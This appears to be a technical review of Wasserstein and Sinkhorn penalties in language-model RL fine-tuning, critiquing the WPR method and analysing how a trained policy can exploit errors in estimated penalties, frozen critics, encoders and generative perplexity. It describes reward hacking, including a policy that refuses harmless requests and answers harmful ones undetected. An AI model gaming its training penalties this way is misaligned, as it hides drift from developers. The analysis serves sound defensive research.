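The best policy also changes more abruptly with β under a W1 penalty than under a KL penalty. Under KL, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Under exact W1, it moves all the probability of each reference response z to whichever response y has the highest r(y) − β c(y, z). Suppose "kitten" earns 0.3 more reward than "cat" or "table". Moving probability from "cat" to "kitten" costs 0.2β, so at β = 1 all of the probability of "cat" moves, and at β = 2 none does. Under KL, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of "kitten" gradually from 0.07 to 0.51. Smoothing makes the change under W1 less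 abrupt, but at β = 1 and λ = 100, the value Na and colleagues use, about 22,000 times as much of the probability of "cat" would still move to "kitten" as would stay. Training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, but a grid search for β should use small steps.

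## A token-level Sinkhorn penalty in reinforcement learning

Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR), which Na and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, trains a language model with a transport penalty on next-token distributions. The main difficulty is speed, because the code must compute a transport plan over a large vocabulary at every position of every response. The shortcuts that make this fast enough also change the penalty.

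### From token embeddings to a penalty on each token

The reference policy is a model that has already been fine-tuned on responses people preferred. The method works as follows:

1. Before training, compute the Euclidean distance between the reference policy's token embeddings. These distances are the ground costs C.
2. For each token, keep the costs to its 512 nearest neighbours and compute K = exp(−λC) with λ = 100, which corresponds to ε = 0.01. Set K to zero for all other pairs, as if the cost between them were infinite. If one token of a pair keeps the other, the pair stays in both directions.
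3. During training, sample a response of up to 256 tokens from the policy. At each position, keep the 128 most probable tokens of each model and the sampled token, and put the remaining probability into one dummy entry.
4. Run up to 10 Sinkhorn iterations for summaries or 50 for dialogue. Stop earlier if the dual potential φ changes by less than 0.0001.
5. Subtract β times the sampled token's potential from the reward at that position.
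6. Update the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how far one update can change the token probabilities. PPO credits each token with later rewards and penalties as well as its own.

Gemma, the main model in the experiments, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. A full table K would have 65 billion entries and take up about 260 gigabytes at four bytes each. The sparse version takes up 12.8 gigabytes. Step 3 then reduces each transport problem to at most 258 entries per model.

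With these shortcuts, 1,000 training steps on four A100 graphics cards took 4.59 hours, 2.5% longer than the 4.48 hours with a KL penalty. Peak memory on one card rose from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

The training command that Na and colleagues released uses the same settings for summaries. Its option names are easy to misread. `kl_ctl` sets the weight β of the transport penalty, and `lam` sets a different λ that PPO uses to assign credit to earlier tokens.

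### Results against a KL penalty

Na and colleagues trained models on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and giving helpful and harmless replies in a dialogue (HH-RLHF). For each comparison, they drew 50 prompts, generated responses from both models and asked GPT-4o which was better. They repeated this five times. The last two columns of the table give each method's win rate against the reference policy.

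| Model and task | WPR against KL | WPR against reference | KL against reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, summaries | 0.608 ± 0.029 | 0.924 | 0.848 |
| Gemma-2B, dialogue | 0.616 ± 0.039 | 0.852 | 0.828 |
| Gemma-7B, summaries | 0.532 | 0.924 | 0.912 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, dialogue | 0.560 | 0.752 | 0.716 |

A win rate measured over 250 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.03 from chance alone. The two Gemma-2B results are therefore clearly above one half, but the Gemma-7B result is only about one standard error above it. The five repeats used new prompts and responses but the same trained models, so the error ranges don't include variation between training runs.

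The code results do not depend on a judge. Na and colleagues trained CodeGemma-7B on APPS, a set of programming problems, with a reward based on running the program. Programs that crashed or failed to compile received a fixed negative reward, and the rest received a reward that rose with the number of tests they passed. On 5,000 test problems, the reference solved 7.84% at the first attempt, the model trained with KL 8.32%, and the model trained with WPR 8.79%. WPR therefore solved about 24 more problems than KL. It was ahead at all three difficulty levels, though by only 0.16 percentage points on the hardest.

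On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, WPR scored 4.27 and KL scored 4.00. KL had the lowest score of the seven penalties tested, and another penalty that, like KL, is based on probability ratios scored 4.26, so this test gives little reason to prefer a transport-based penalty.

Total variation is the transport distance with an all-or-nothing cost, so any advantage WPR has over it should come from WPR's graded distances. On summaries, WPR won 61% of comparisons with KL, while total variation won 5%. Forward KL, which averages the log-ratio over the reference's tokens instead of the policy's, won 4%. Na and colleagues attribute these poor results to exploding probability ratios.

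The formula for these penalties suggests another explanation. It penalises a sampled token by f(u)/u, where u is the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, and f is the function that defines the divergence. PPO treats this penalty as a fixed reward, so the correct penalty is the derivative f′(u). For the ordinary KL penalty, the two differ only by a constant, which is harmless. For the other divergences, they can have opposite effects. Under forward KL, a token whose probability has doubled gets a bonus of 0.35, and one whose probability has halved gets a penalty of 1.39, which pushes the policy away from the reference. Under total variation, the doubled token gets a penalty of 0.25 and the halved one a penalty of 0.5, although the halved token should get a bonus. If the training code follows the printed formula, only the comparison with ordinary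 KL is a fair test.

Na and colleagues tried eight values of β for each method and evaluated the best resulting model. They report that WPR worked over a wider range of β than the ratio-based penalties, but they do not plot true quality against the reward model's score during training. The win rates are evidence of better final models, but they don't show whether a transport penalty delays the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues observed. The code experiment can't show this either, because it has no learned reward model to exploit.

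### The number of iterations matters most

Na and colleagues also varied the settings for summaries with Gemma-2B, usually one at a time.

| Change from the default | Win rate against KL |
|---|---|
| None | 0.608 ± 0.029 |
| Cosine distance instead of Euclidean | 0.644 ± 0.047 |
| Token embeddings from Gemma-7B | 0.556 |
| 256 nearest neighbours instead of 512 | 0.572 ± 0.025 |
| Top 64 tokens instead of 128 | 0.528 ± 0.032 |
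| Top 256 tokens | 0.584 |
| λ = 10 instead of 100 | 0.552 ± 0.010 |
| λ = 50 | 0.564 |
| λ = 200 | 0.612 |
| 5 Sinkhorn iterations instead of 10 | 0.328 ± 0.026 |
| 30 Sinkhorn iterations | 0.536 ± 0.029 |

Halving the number of iterations had by far the largest effect, and the resulting model lost about two thirds of its comparisons with KL. Changes to the distances themselves (the first three after the default) moved the win rate by about 0.05 at most, which could be chance.

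Na and colleagues attribute the result at five iterations to insufficient convergence. The win rate was 0.07 lower at thirty iterations than at ten, a difference of less than two standard errors. If the potential had almost converged after ten iterations, twenty more should hardly matter. But the potential may not converge at all, because step 2 deletes entries from K.

### The sign and the "constant" in the derivation

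Na and colleagues define the Sinkhorn scaling vector as u = exp(λφ), which contradicts the minus sign in their formula for the potential, φ = −(1/λ) log u. They take that formula from Cuturi and Doucet's *Fast Computation of Wasserstein Barycenters* (2013), where the minus sign already appears.

A two-token example is enough to check the sign. Suppose the policy gives the tokens probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference gives each 0.5. The first Sinkhorn update makes u larger for the first token, which the policy overuses, so only the plus sign gives this token the larger penalty.

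The training code probably has the correct sign. Na and colleagues found a correlation of 0.917 between the transport penalty and the KL penalty during training on summaries. The wrong sign would tend to make this correlation negative.

The part of the distance that the penalty leaves out, which Na and colleagues call constant, also changes with the policy.

For example, suppose two tokens are a distance of 1 apart, the reference gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and there is no smoothing. Suppose also that the policy's potentials are shifted to sum to zero, as Cuturi and Doucet do. If the policy's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, its average potential is 0.2 and the omitted part is −0.1. If the policy's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, its average potential is 0 and the omitted part is +0.1. The distance is 0.1 in both cases.

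The gradient is still correct at the current policy, by the envelope theorem. Cuturi and Doucet prove the corresponding result for exact transport, that any optimal dual vector is a subgradient of the distance (a generalization of the gradient to points where a function has kinks). WPR computes new potentials for every batch of responses, so this error doesn't harm training. But the average penalty is not an estimate of the distance, so developers can't use it to monitor the distance.

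### When the remaining entries allow no valid plan

If neither of the two tokens in the sign check is among the other's 512 nearest neighbours, K has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so no probability can move between the tokens. The plan's rows must sum to 0.6 and 0.4 and its columns to 0.5 and 0.5, but a plan that moves no probability has equal row and column sums. The transport problem therefore has no solution, and the distance is infinite.

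The Sinkhorn algorithm still runs, and Baradat and Ventre (2022) prove in *Convergence of the Sinkhorn algorithm when the Schrödinger problem has no solution* that it ends up alternating between two plans, one with the correct row sums and one with the correct column sums. In this example, it alternates from the first iteration. The diagonal entries are 0.6 and 0.4 after each row update and 0.5 and 0.5 after each column update.

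The plans settle into this pattern, but the potentials keep growing. Each further iteration multiplies u by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for the first token and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the second. After T iterations, the potential of each token is

φ = (1/λ) × [ log(policy probability) + (T − 1) × log(policy probability / reference probability) ].

The second term is the log-ratio from the ordinary KL penalty, multiplied by (T − 1)/λ. Since the reward falls by βφ, the first term acts as a small bonus for improbable tokens. The penalty no longer contains any token distance, and the number of iterations sets its strength.

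The next table shows how much higher the overused token's potential is when λ = 100. In the first two columns of results, the tokens are neighbours, so the algorithm converges.

| Iterations | Tokens 0.02 apart | Tokens 0.1 apart | Not neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| 30 | 0.009 | 0.086 | 0.122 |
| 50 | 0.009 | 0.086 | 0.203 |

After ten iterations, the potentials of tokens that are 0.1 apart differ by almost the same amount as those of tokens with no connection. The distance affects this difference only once the potentials have grown to about the size of the distance.

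With more than two tokens, a valid plan exists only if, for every group of tokens, the reference gives the tokens connected to the group at least as much probability as the policy gives the group. A list of 512 neighbours covers only 0.2% of the vocabulary, and the plausible next words in a sentence often have unrelated meanings, so many of them will not be neighbours. Whenever training moves probability from one unconnected group to another, the condition fails. The dummy entry could carry probability between groups if moving to and from it had a finite cost. A more direct solution is to give every deleted pair the same large but finite cost, which makes a valid plan possible again.

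Deleting entries can therefore make the transport distance infinite even when both models use the same tokens, which removes one of its advantages over KL.

They plot the change in φ at each iteration for Gemma-2B on the dialogue data to show that the shortened calculation converges. This is weak evidence, because at small ε, φ changes slowly even when the plan is far from valid. In the example without a solution, φ changes by only about 0.002 per iteration, while both row sums stay wrong by 0.1 after every column update. Their code also adds small constants to the denominators to prevent numerical errors. These constants eventually stop φ from growing, at a level that depends on the constants rather than on the token distances.

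### How much the token distances contribute

Even for neighbours, ten iterations may be too few for the distances to affect the result. Na and colleagues measured an average embedding distance between the ten most probable next tokens of 3.59 for a model trained with WPR and 3.78 for one trained with KL. They present this as evidence that WPR makes the candidates more coherent. If these figures are on the same scale as the ground costs, a typical entry of K is exp(−359), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. With exact arithmetic, the potentials in the two-token example would need nearly 900 iterations to reach a difference of 3.6.

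WPR would then be close to a KL penalty with weight β(T − 1)/λ. For summaries, β is 0.05 and T is 10, so this weight is 0.0045, close to the 0.005 that Na and colleagues found to be the best β for the KL penalty itself. Five iterations would lower the weight to 0.002 and thirty would raise it to 0.0145, so the result at five iterations could be poor because the penalty is too weak. For dialogue, the weight would be about 0.00025 if all 50 iterations ran, a quarter of the 0.001 used for the KL penalty.

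Other results do not fit this explanation. Ten iterations at λ = 200 give a weight of 0.00225, almost the same as five iterations at λ = 100, yet the win rates were 0.612 and 0.328 respectively. Na and colleagues also multiplied each penalty by its own β and plotted one against the other. The fitted line had a slope of 0.58, but if this explanation were right, it would be about 0.9. They also show one response in which the transport penalty is small where the policy shifts probability to a similar word and large where it shifts probability to unrelated words. Differences between training runs might explain the win rates, but would not easily explain the slope. The distances probably have some effect, though the published results do not show how large it is.

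A control experiment could settle this by assigning the token embeddings to the wrong tokens at random, keeping everything else the same and training again. If the shuffled version also won about 60% of its comparisons with KL, the distances between meanings could not be the reason for the gain.

### What a sum over tokens leaves out

To test whether the penalty reflects differences in meaning, Na and colleagues used BERTScore, which rates the similarity of two texts by matching their token embeddings. They computed the score between responses from the policy and the reference, then correlated it with the negative of each response's average penalty.

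| | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 0.173 | 0.017 |
| Transport penalty | 0.216 | 0.175 |

The transport penalty did better on both tasks, but a correlation of 0.216 means it accounts for less than 5% of the variation in similarity.

The relationship is likely to be weak even if the token distances work perfectly, because swapping one token can reverse an answer while adding little to the penalty. In the earlier example of a patient asking about a medicine, the token distances added up to only 0.16, but the distance between whole responses was 0.8. After the swap, the reference model may generate a fluent justification for the wrong answer, and the policy can match it token for token without further penalty.

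Earlier work in reinforcement learning instead compared trajectories, the complete sequences of states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Distance Regularisation, with Applications to Multipolicy Learning* (Abdullah, Pacchiano and Draief, 2018) maps each trajectory to a point in a metric space and measures the Wasserstein distance between the resulting distributions. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (2019) also embeds trajectories and uses the distance between the embeddings to guide training. For a language model, the trajectory is the whole response. If the encoder places opposite answers far apart, this distance reflects the full effect of reversing an answer, but the developer has to estimate the distance from samples.

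## How a policy can exploit errors in the estimated penalty

An estimated penalty changes the objective of training. Let D be the intended distance between the policy and the reference, and let e be D minus the estimate, so that e is positive when the estimate is too low. Training then maximises

reward − β × estimate = (reward − β × D) + β × e.

The expression in brackets is the intended objective. The term βe is a bonus for policies whose distance the estimator underestimates.

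The resulting loss has a simple bound. The policy that training chooses must do at least as well on the training objective as the policy that is best under the intended objective:

intended(chosen) + β × e(chosen) ≥ intended(best) + β × e(best).

Rearranging gives

intended(best) − intended(chosen) ≤ β × (e(chosen) − e(best)).

If training stops short of the maximum, the shortfall adds to the right-hand side.

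Only the difference between the two errors matters. An estimate that is 0.3 too high for every policy does no harm, but overestimating the distance only for the best policy is as harmful as underestimating it by the same amount for the chosen policy. In the earlier single-reference example, a perfect copy of the reference has an average estimate of 0.48 but a true distance of 0, so its e is −0.48. A policy that always answers "yes" has an average estimate of 0.40, which is correct. If both earn the same reward, training selects the second policy and loses 0.40β, close to the bound of 0.48β.

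In that example the estimate is lowest at the wrong policy, so the penalty alone pushes training towards that policy. An undetected change is one that substantially increases the intended distance but barely changes the estimate. If the estimate is lowest at the reference, training favours such a change only if it also raises the reward. The table compares an undetected change with a modest change that the estimator measures correctly, at β = 1.

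| | Reward gain | Intended distance | Estimate | Intended objective | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Undetected change | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

Training selects the undetected change and loses 0.3, within the bound of 0.7. The real damage may be greater, because the intended objective still treats the reward model's score as correct. If the gain of 0.6 is a reward model error, the penalty has failed in the case it was meant to handle.

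### Choosing among many policies

Suppose training chooses among 1,000 policies that are equally good under the intended objective, and the errors in their estimated penalties are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. A developer who tests one policy at random will typically find an error of about 0.08 in either direction. But training picks the policy whose penalty is underestimated the most, by about 0.32 on average. With a million policies, the average would be about 0.49.

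Policies also differ in how good they are. If the intended objective varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 as well, and β = 1, the top scorer among 1,000 policies is about 0.46 above the average on the training objective, and half of that lead comes from the error. The more the estimator's errors vary relative to the real differences between policies, the more of the apparent gain is error.

In real training, the candidates are not independent because similar policies have similar errors, so 1,000 updates give far fewer than 1,000 independent chances to find a large error. However, a gradient step follows the slope of e directly, which can lead to a large error faster than random selection would.

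A critic's accuracy on a fixed pair of models is weak evidence of its accuracy on the pair that training ends with, because training moves the policy towards distributions whose distance the critic underestimates. Korotin and colleagues built their test distributions from randomly chosen functions, which is a sensible way to measure typical errors but is unlikely to produce such cases. The GANPO stress test has the same limitation, since it scored randomly sampled responses and did not include a policy trained against the discriminator.

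### Noise that averages out and errors that persist

If the training code draws new responses for every update, part of the error changes each time, and the policy cannot adapt to random errors in a batch that has not been drawn yet. For example, with 1,000 new responses from each model and embeddings of length 1, the gap of a fixed critic has a standard deviation of at most 0.045. Averaged over 100 updates in which the policy hardly changes, the error from this source has a standard deviation of at most about 0.0045.

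The estimator's average value for a policy can differ from the intended distance. This difference depends only on the policy, so training can exploit it. The bias of the plug-in estimate is one such difference, even though it comes from sampling. It favors policies with less varied responses because it is smaller for them; it would be harmless if it were the same for every policy. A Sinkhorn divergence with squared costs and strong smoothing also penalizes a loss of variety too little, because it mainly compares the means.

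Random errors persist when the code reuses them. For example, the accidental gaps and clusters in stored reference responses stay the same throughout training. Selecting a checkpoint by its estimated distance has a similar effect. If a developer saves 50 equally distant checkpoints, estimates each distance once with a standard deviation of 0.045, and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about 0.10 too low.

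### Persistent errors in each kind of estimator

If a sliced estimator reuses the same 100 directions at every update, it cannot detect a shift perpendicular to all of them. With 1,280-coordinate embeddings, the policy can shift every embedding within the remaining 1,180 dimensions without increasing the estimated penalty. For a shift in a random direction, the rescaled estimate is roughly correct at first, but the penalty applies only to the part of the shift that lies along the 100 directions. The other part has about 96% of the original length. Even the 1,024 directions that SOL uses with GPT-2 Large would leave 256 dimensions unmeasured if they were fixed throughout training. Drawing new directions at every update removes this error, but it doesn't help with changes that random projections barely detect, such as a move to the policy with 2,000 answers on the coordinate axes.

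**Outdated critics.** An outdated potential can only underestimate the distance, so the error from a delay in updating it always favours moving the policy. A frozen critic also scores texts one at a time and averages the scores. Franca and Tong (2026) point out in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that always producing the best-scoring text is optimal under such a measure. Among policies with equal reward, the one with the lowest penalty therefore always gives the response that the critic scores most favourably. The true transport distance would rise as the policy narrowed in this way.

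A critic that is just a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates compares only the mean embeddings. A policy can therefore replace moderate opinions with a mix of two opposite ones without raising the estimated penalty, as long as the mean embedding stays the same. Retraining the same critic doesn't help, because no choice of weights makes it sensitive to this change.

If a token-level penalty considered only each model's 128 most probable tokens, the policy could move 1% of its probability at each position from suitable to unsuitable tokens, all outside both lists, and the penalty would stay at zero. About 92% of 256-token responses would then contain at least one of the unsuitable tokens. Na and colleagues always include the sampled token in the transport problem, which avoids the simplest form of this exploit. A penalty on whole responses similarly misses any text after the encoder's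 cut-off length.

If the penalty is estimated from responses pooled across prompts, swapping answers between prompts does not change it. A policy could therefore start to refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones, as long as the overall mix of responses stayed the same.

If a separate, fixed encoder reads the responses, the policy can lower the penalty only by changing what it writes. In methods such as ENIGMA and GANPO, the policy computes some of the vectors being compared, so training can also lower the penalty by changing those vectors without changing the texts. In the extreme case, a developer uses the current policy as the encoder for both models' texts and computes distances between its hidden states. The policy could then halve every hidden state, which would halve every distance, and double the states again in a later layer so that its token probabilities stay the same. Scaling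 each vector to length 1 prevents this, but the policy could still lower the penalty by changing the vectors in other ways.

### When the ground cost is at fault

Some undetected changes would remain even with unlimited samples and a perfect critic, because the encoder places texts with different meanings close together. It helps to split the error into two parts:

e = (intended distance − distance under the encoder's cost) + (distance under the encoder's cost − estimate).

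The second part is the estimation error, which more samples, more directions or a better critic can reduce. The first part comes from the ground cost and doesn't depend on the estimator. In the earlier dosage example, even an exact calculation would give almost no distance between a policy that answers "take 5 mg" and one that answers "take 50 mg".

Franca and Tong found evidence that the encoder can matter more than the estimator. They ranked text generators with four measures of distance between collections of texts, including MAUVE and the energy distance. With one fixed encoder, the four rankings were nearly identical. Changing the encoder moved one model, ELF-M, from second place to ninth.

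*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes how an attacker can use such disagreements between encoders. The attacker uses a proxy encoder to measure meaning, and looks for the paraphrase that moves a target encoder's embedding furthest while staying close to the original text in the proxy's embedding. For small changes, each encoder's response is approximately a linear map, which gives a matrix for the squared movement of its embedding. The largest ratio of the target's squared movement to the proxy's is a generalised eigenvalue of the two matrices.

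The same calculation applies to a penalty, with the penalty's encoder in place of the proxy and a more trustworthy measure of meaning in place of the target. If the largest ratio is 100, some change that moves the trusted embedding by 1 moves the penalty's embedding by only 0.1. The calculation is local and uses continuous directions, but texts are discrete, so there may be no actual text in the worst direction. It also concerns a deliberate attacker, whereas a policy does not look for such texts on purpose. But if these texts earn more reward, training can favor them with almost no added penalty.

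### Training against a fixed image encoder

One could test for this exploitation directly by training a language model against an estimated transport penalty and then measuring its distance from the reference with a different encoder and estimator. The ENIGMA experiments by Seneque and colleagues did part of this by measuring the change in the model's outputs separately, but the transport term's weight was too small for exploiting it to improve the training objective much. The BERTScore comparison by Na and colleagues concerns individual responses, not the distance between the two distributions.

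Image generators provide stronger evidence. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied generators trained to minimise the Fréchet distance to real images, the distance used in the FID score. They first learned a single pattern to add to every image from an unchanged generator, solely to lower the distance under the Inception encoder. The distance fell from 3.31 to 2.56, although the pattern was plainly visible as noise.

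They then trained a generator against the same encoder. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, the Fréchet score improved by 29.4% under Inception but worsened by 8.5% under CLIP, an encoder not used in the training. Visual quality can therefore decline while the distance used in training keeps falling, and measuring with a second encoder can reveal the problem.

Sampling error probably doesn't explain this result, because *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), which introduced the training loss, estimates the distance from far more images than a training batch contains. Gao and colleagues blame the fixed encoders, which each capture only some aspects of an image. The Fréchet distance also compares only means and covariances, so the measure itself may be part of the cause.

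The generator had a stronger incentive to exploit errors in the estimate than a policy under a penalty would have, because its only task was to lower the estimated distance. A policy starts at the reference and moves away only to increase reward. An image generator can also adjust pixels by tiny amounts, which makes changes that exploit these errors easier to find than in text.

### Gaming generative perplexity

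For text, the clearest examples concern generative perplexity, or how predictable texts are to a fixed scoring model. Researchers often use it for diffusion language models, because nobody can compute the exact probabilities of those models' texts. Its logarithm, for texts of a fixed length, is proportional to

entropy of the generator + KL divergence from the generator to the scoring model.

A generator can therefore improve its score by losing variety. A generator that always writes the scoring model's most probable text gets the best possible score, a better score than an exact copy of the scoring model gets. A KL penalty is safe from this form of collapse because it contains only the second term.

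Researchers usually report the entropy of the tokens within each text as a safeguard, but Franca and Tong show that this fails too. They built four generators that need no training and write incoherent text. One of them, Periodic-400, cycles through the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and produces the same text every time. The table compares it with real web text and trained models, using 1,024 texts from each source.

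| Texts | Generative perplexity (lower is better) | Entropy within each text | MAUVE (higher is better) | Energy distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Autoregressive model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 | 0.41 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 | 0.43 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 | 2.39 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 | 28.60 |

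Periodic-400 scores better than most of the trained models on perplexity and better than all of them on entropy. On a second collection of shorter texts, a 64-token version had a perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real text.

Franca and Tong designed these generators to fool the score, but trained models can also score well while matching real text poorly. CoBit-M has the best perplexity of the trained models in their comparison but the worst average rank on measures that compare whole collections of texts. As its number of sampling steps rose, its perplexity improved while its energy distance from real text grew, because its texts became more alike. *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reports that raising the probability below which the sampler discards tokens pushed generative perplexity to suspiciously low values while the samples became repetitive. *Generative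 Frontiers* (2026) warns that highly repetitive text can reach competitive values. A developer who tunes settings against such a score may therefore exploit it without meaning to.

The score also favours texts from the model that computes it. Kornhardt and colleagues used GPT-2 Large as the scoring model and obtained a lower perplexity for GPT-2 Large's own texts (7.5) than for those of the larger GPT-2 XL (8.5).

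MAUVE, the energy distance and the other collection-level measures all rejected the four artificial generators. This is encouraging for transport distances, which also compare collections. However, the generators were designed to exploit a different score and had not been optimised against these measures. Detecting their texts is easier than resisting a policy that trains against the measures themselves.

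### Discriminator-estimated penalties in reinforcement learning

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained policies against an estimated penalty and measured the outcome independently. They used a different kind of distance, and four of their five environments involve no language model. These are simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and insulin treatment, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. Each environment has a true reward and a flawed proxy. In the traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short journeys. A policy trained on the proxy alone blocks the slip road so the cars already on the motorway can drive fast.

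The penalty compares how often the policy and a base policy, which corresponds to the reference, visit each state and take each action. These frequencies can't be computed directly in the larger environments, so a discriminator learns to estimate the logarithm of their ratio. The training code alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise either the KL divergence or the χ² divergence. The KL divergence averages the log-ratio, while the χ² divergence averages the ratio itself and so penalises visits to states that are rare under the base policy much more heavily. Underestimating the log-ratio by 1 would cut a state's contribution to the χ² penalty by 63%.

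They also compared the estimated penalty with an exact one on the policy's choice of action in each state. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Both penalties use the χ² divergence.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
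| Exact penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Estimated penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

The estimated penalty did better than the exact one in all four environments. In the insulin simulation, two policies can choose nearly the same doses in each state and still produce very different glucose levels over time, so the exact penalty can be small even when the outcomes differ greatly. An imperfect estimate of a more relevant distance can therefore be a better penalty than the exact value of a less relevant one. The same applies to language models if a sum of token distances misses a reversed answer that a distance between whole responses would detect.

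Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the discriminator with the exact log-ratio on a policy trained against the discriminator, which is the right kind of policy to test. They found good agreement, but plotted it only for the insulin simulation and for state frequencies, which are far simpler than a distribution over texts.

In the traffic simulation, however, the estimated KL penalty on states gave a median reward of −1.34 with a standard deviation of 22.6 over five runs, which is consistent with one run failing completely. All five runs succeeded when the penalty weight was multiplied by 2.5. The original weight may have been too low, or the discriminator may have underestimated the divergence, and a larger weight would compensate for either. In the pandemic simulation, one setting of the same penalty gave a median reward of −58, worse than training with no penalty.

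To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues limited the size of the discriminator's term in the reward. Once the term reaches this limit, the policy can move to even less familiar states without increasing the penalty. The limit can therefore cause a persistent error in the estimated penalty.

Their guarantee for the true reward depends on the true divergence, so it weakens when the estimate is too low. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure each reward in its own standard deviations. The improvement in true reward is then at least

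(improvement in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

Suppose r is 0.6 and the proxy has improved by 1. If χ² is 1, the true reward has improved by at least 0.33. If χ² is estimated to be 1 but is actually 4, the formula guarantees only that the true reward has not fallen by more than 1.

For the fifth environment, a language model, Laidlaw and colleagues computed the penalties exactly from token probabilities rather than estimating them. The results show that exact penalties can fail too. With the KL penalty at its best weight, the policy's win rate against the base policy fell to 12% in one of five runs. With the χ² penalty, it stayed between 52% and 54%.

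### A small β and a retrained critic

β limits how much a policy can gain from errors in the estimated penalty. If embeddings have length 1, and the estimate is never negative and is not too high for the best policy, the loss under the intended objective is at most 2β. This limit is not very reassuring, because a penalty prevents harmful changes only if β times the distance is comparable to the available reward. Lowering β therefore reduces the harm from errors by weakening the whole penalty. The limit also doesn't prevent the developer from misjudging the policy. If the estimate is 0.1 and the intended distance is 0.8, average quality may have fallen by eight times as much as the developer believes possible, whatever β is.

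A critic that keeps training can correct such errors, because when the policy moves into a region that the critic scores wrongly, the new responses become training data for the critic. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tested this by training student language models to imitate GPT-5-Chat. A discriminator learns to score GPT-5-Chat's responses above the student's, and its score is the student's reward. In one version, they trained the discriminator on the student's responses for two epochs and then froze it. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, unlike anything GPT-5-Chat had written. In the other version, the discriminator kept training alongside the student, and they saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps.

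This is the most direct evidence that retraining helps with text, but it is limited because the discriminator provided the whole reward and has no ground cost. Ye and colleagues also chose the checkpoints for their main results partly for acceptable response length, so those results cannot show whether length ever drifted. The discriminator also needs initial training. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 on their main test with that training and 49.0 without it, slightly below the 49.2 that ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-5-Chat's responses achieved.

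Training on a fixed signal leads to exploitation only sometimes. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes students that learn from a teacher model's scores of their own responses. In one pairing of teacher and student, accuracy rose by 16.2 percentage points and the student's behaviour came to resemble the teacher's. In another, the student concentrated on a narrow set of pathological outputs because it overfitted to faulty responses that it already produced before training and that the teacher scored highly.

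A critic retrained continuously on only the latest responses could stop penalising an earlier exploit, and the policy could then return to it. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the reward depends on which student responses the discriminator trains against, and adds persistent comparisons to stabilise the reward.

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies another weakness in the method of Ye and colleagues. For a given average score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all the student's responses to a prompt have the same score. But the student learns from the differences between those scores, so the discriminator may distinguish the student from the teacher without showing which responses are to blame. A Wasserstein critic's objective depends only on the average score, so it does not favour equal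 scores.

Retraining the critic also cannot correct errors in the encoder that supplies its inputs. If two texts have almost the same embedding, a critic within the Lipschitz limit must give them almost the same score, however long it trains. Gao and colleagues address this by training an additional image encoder to maximize the distance between real and generated images, while the generator is trained to reduce it. They report better Fréchet scores with the encoders used in training and with others that were not.

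An encoder trained this way could raise the distance just by enlarging its embeddings. Gao and colleagues prevent that by rescaling the embeddings to keep the mean and covariance fixed for real images. Using the same approach for a penalty on a language model would change the ground cost throughout training. The penalty might then be harder to exploit, but a distance of 0.2 early in training would not be comparable to a distance of 0.2 later.

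## Checking and protecting the estimate during training

Nobody can compute the true distance for whole responses, so a developer has to test the estimate on cases with a known answer. This is easiest before training, when the policy and the reference are the same model. A reasonable order is:

1. Split the stored reference responses to each prompt into two random halves and compute the distance between the halves. Repeat this with about 20 splits. The average is the noise floor, and the spread shows how much a single estimate varies. Each half should contain as many responses per prompt as a training batch, because the floor depends on that number.
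2. Run a permutation test on the two halves, then on the reference and a slightly altered copy of it.
3. Make known changes to one half, such as paraphrases and negations, and see whether the estimate ranks them sensibly.
4. Vary the sample size, the smoothing strength ε, the number of slices and the number of iterations until the results settle.

### Permutation tests

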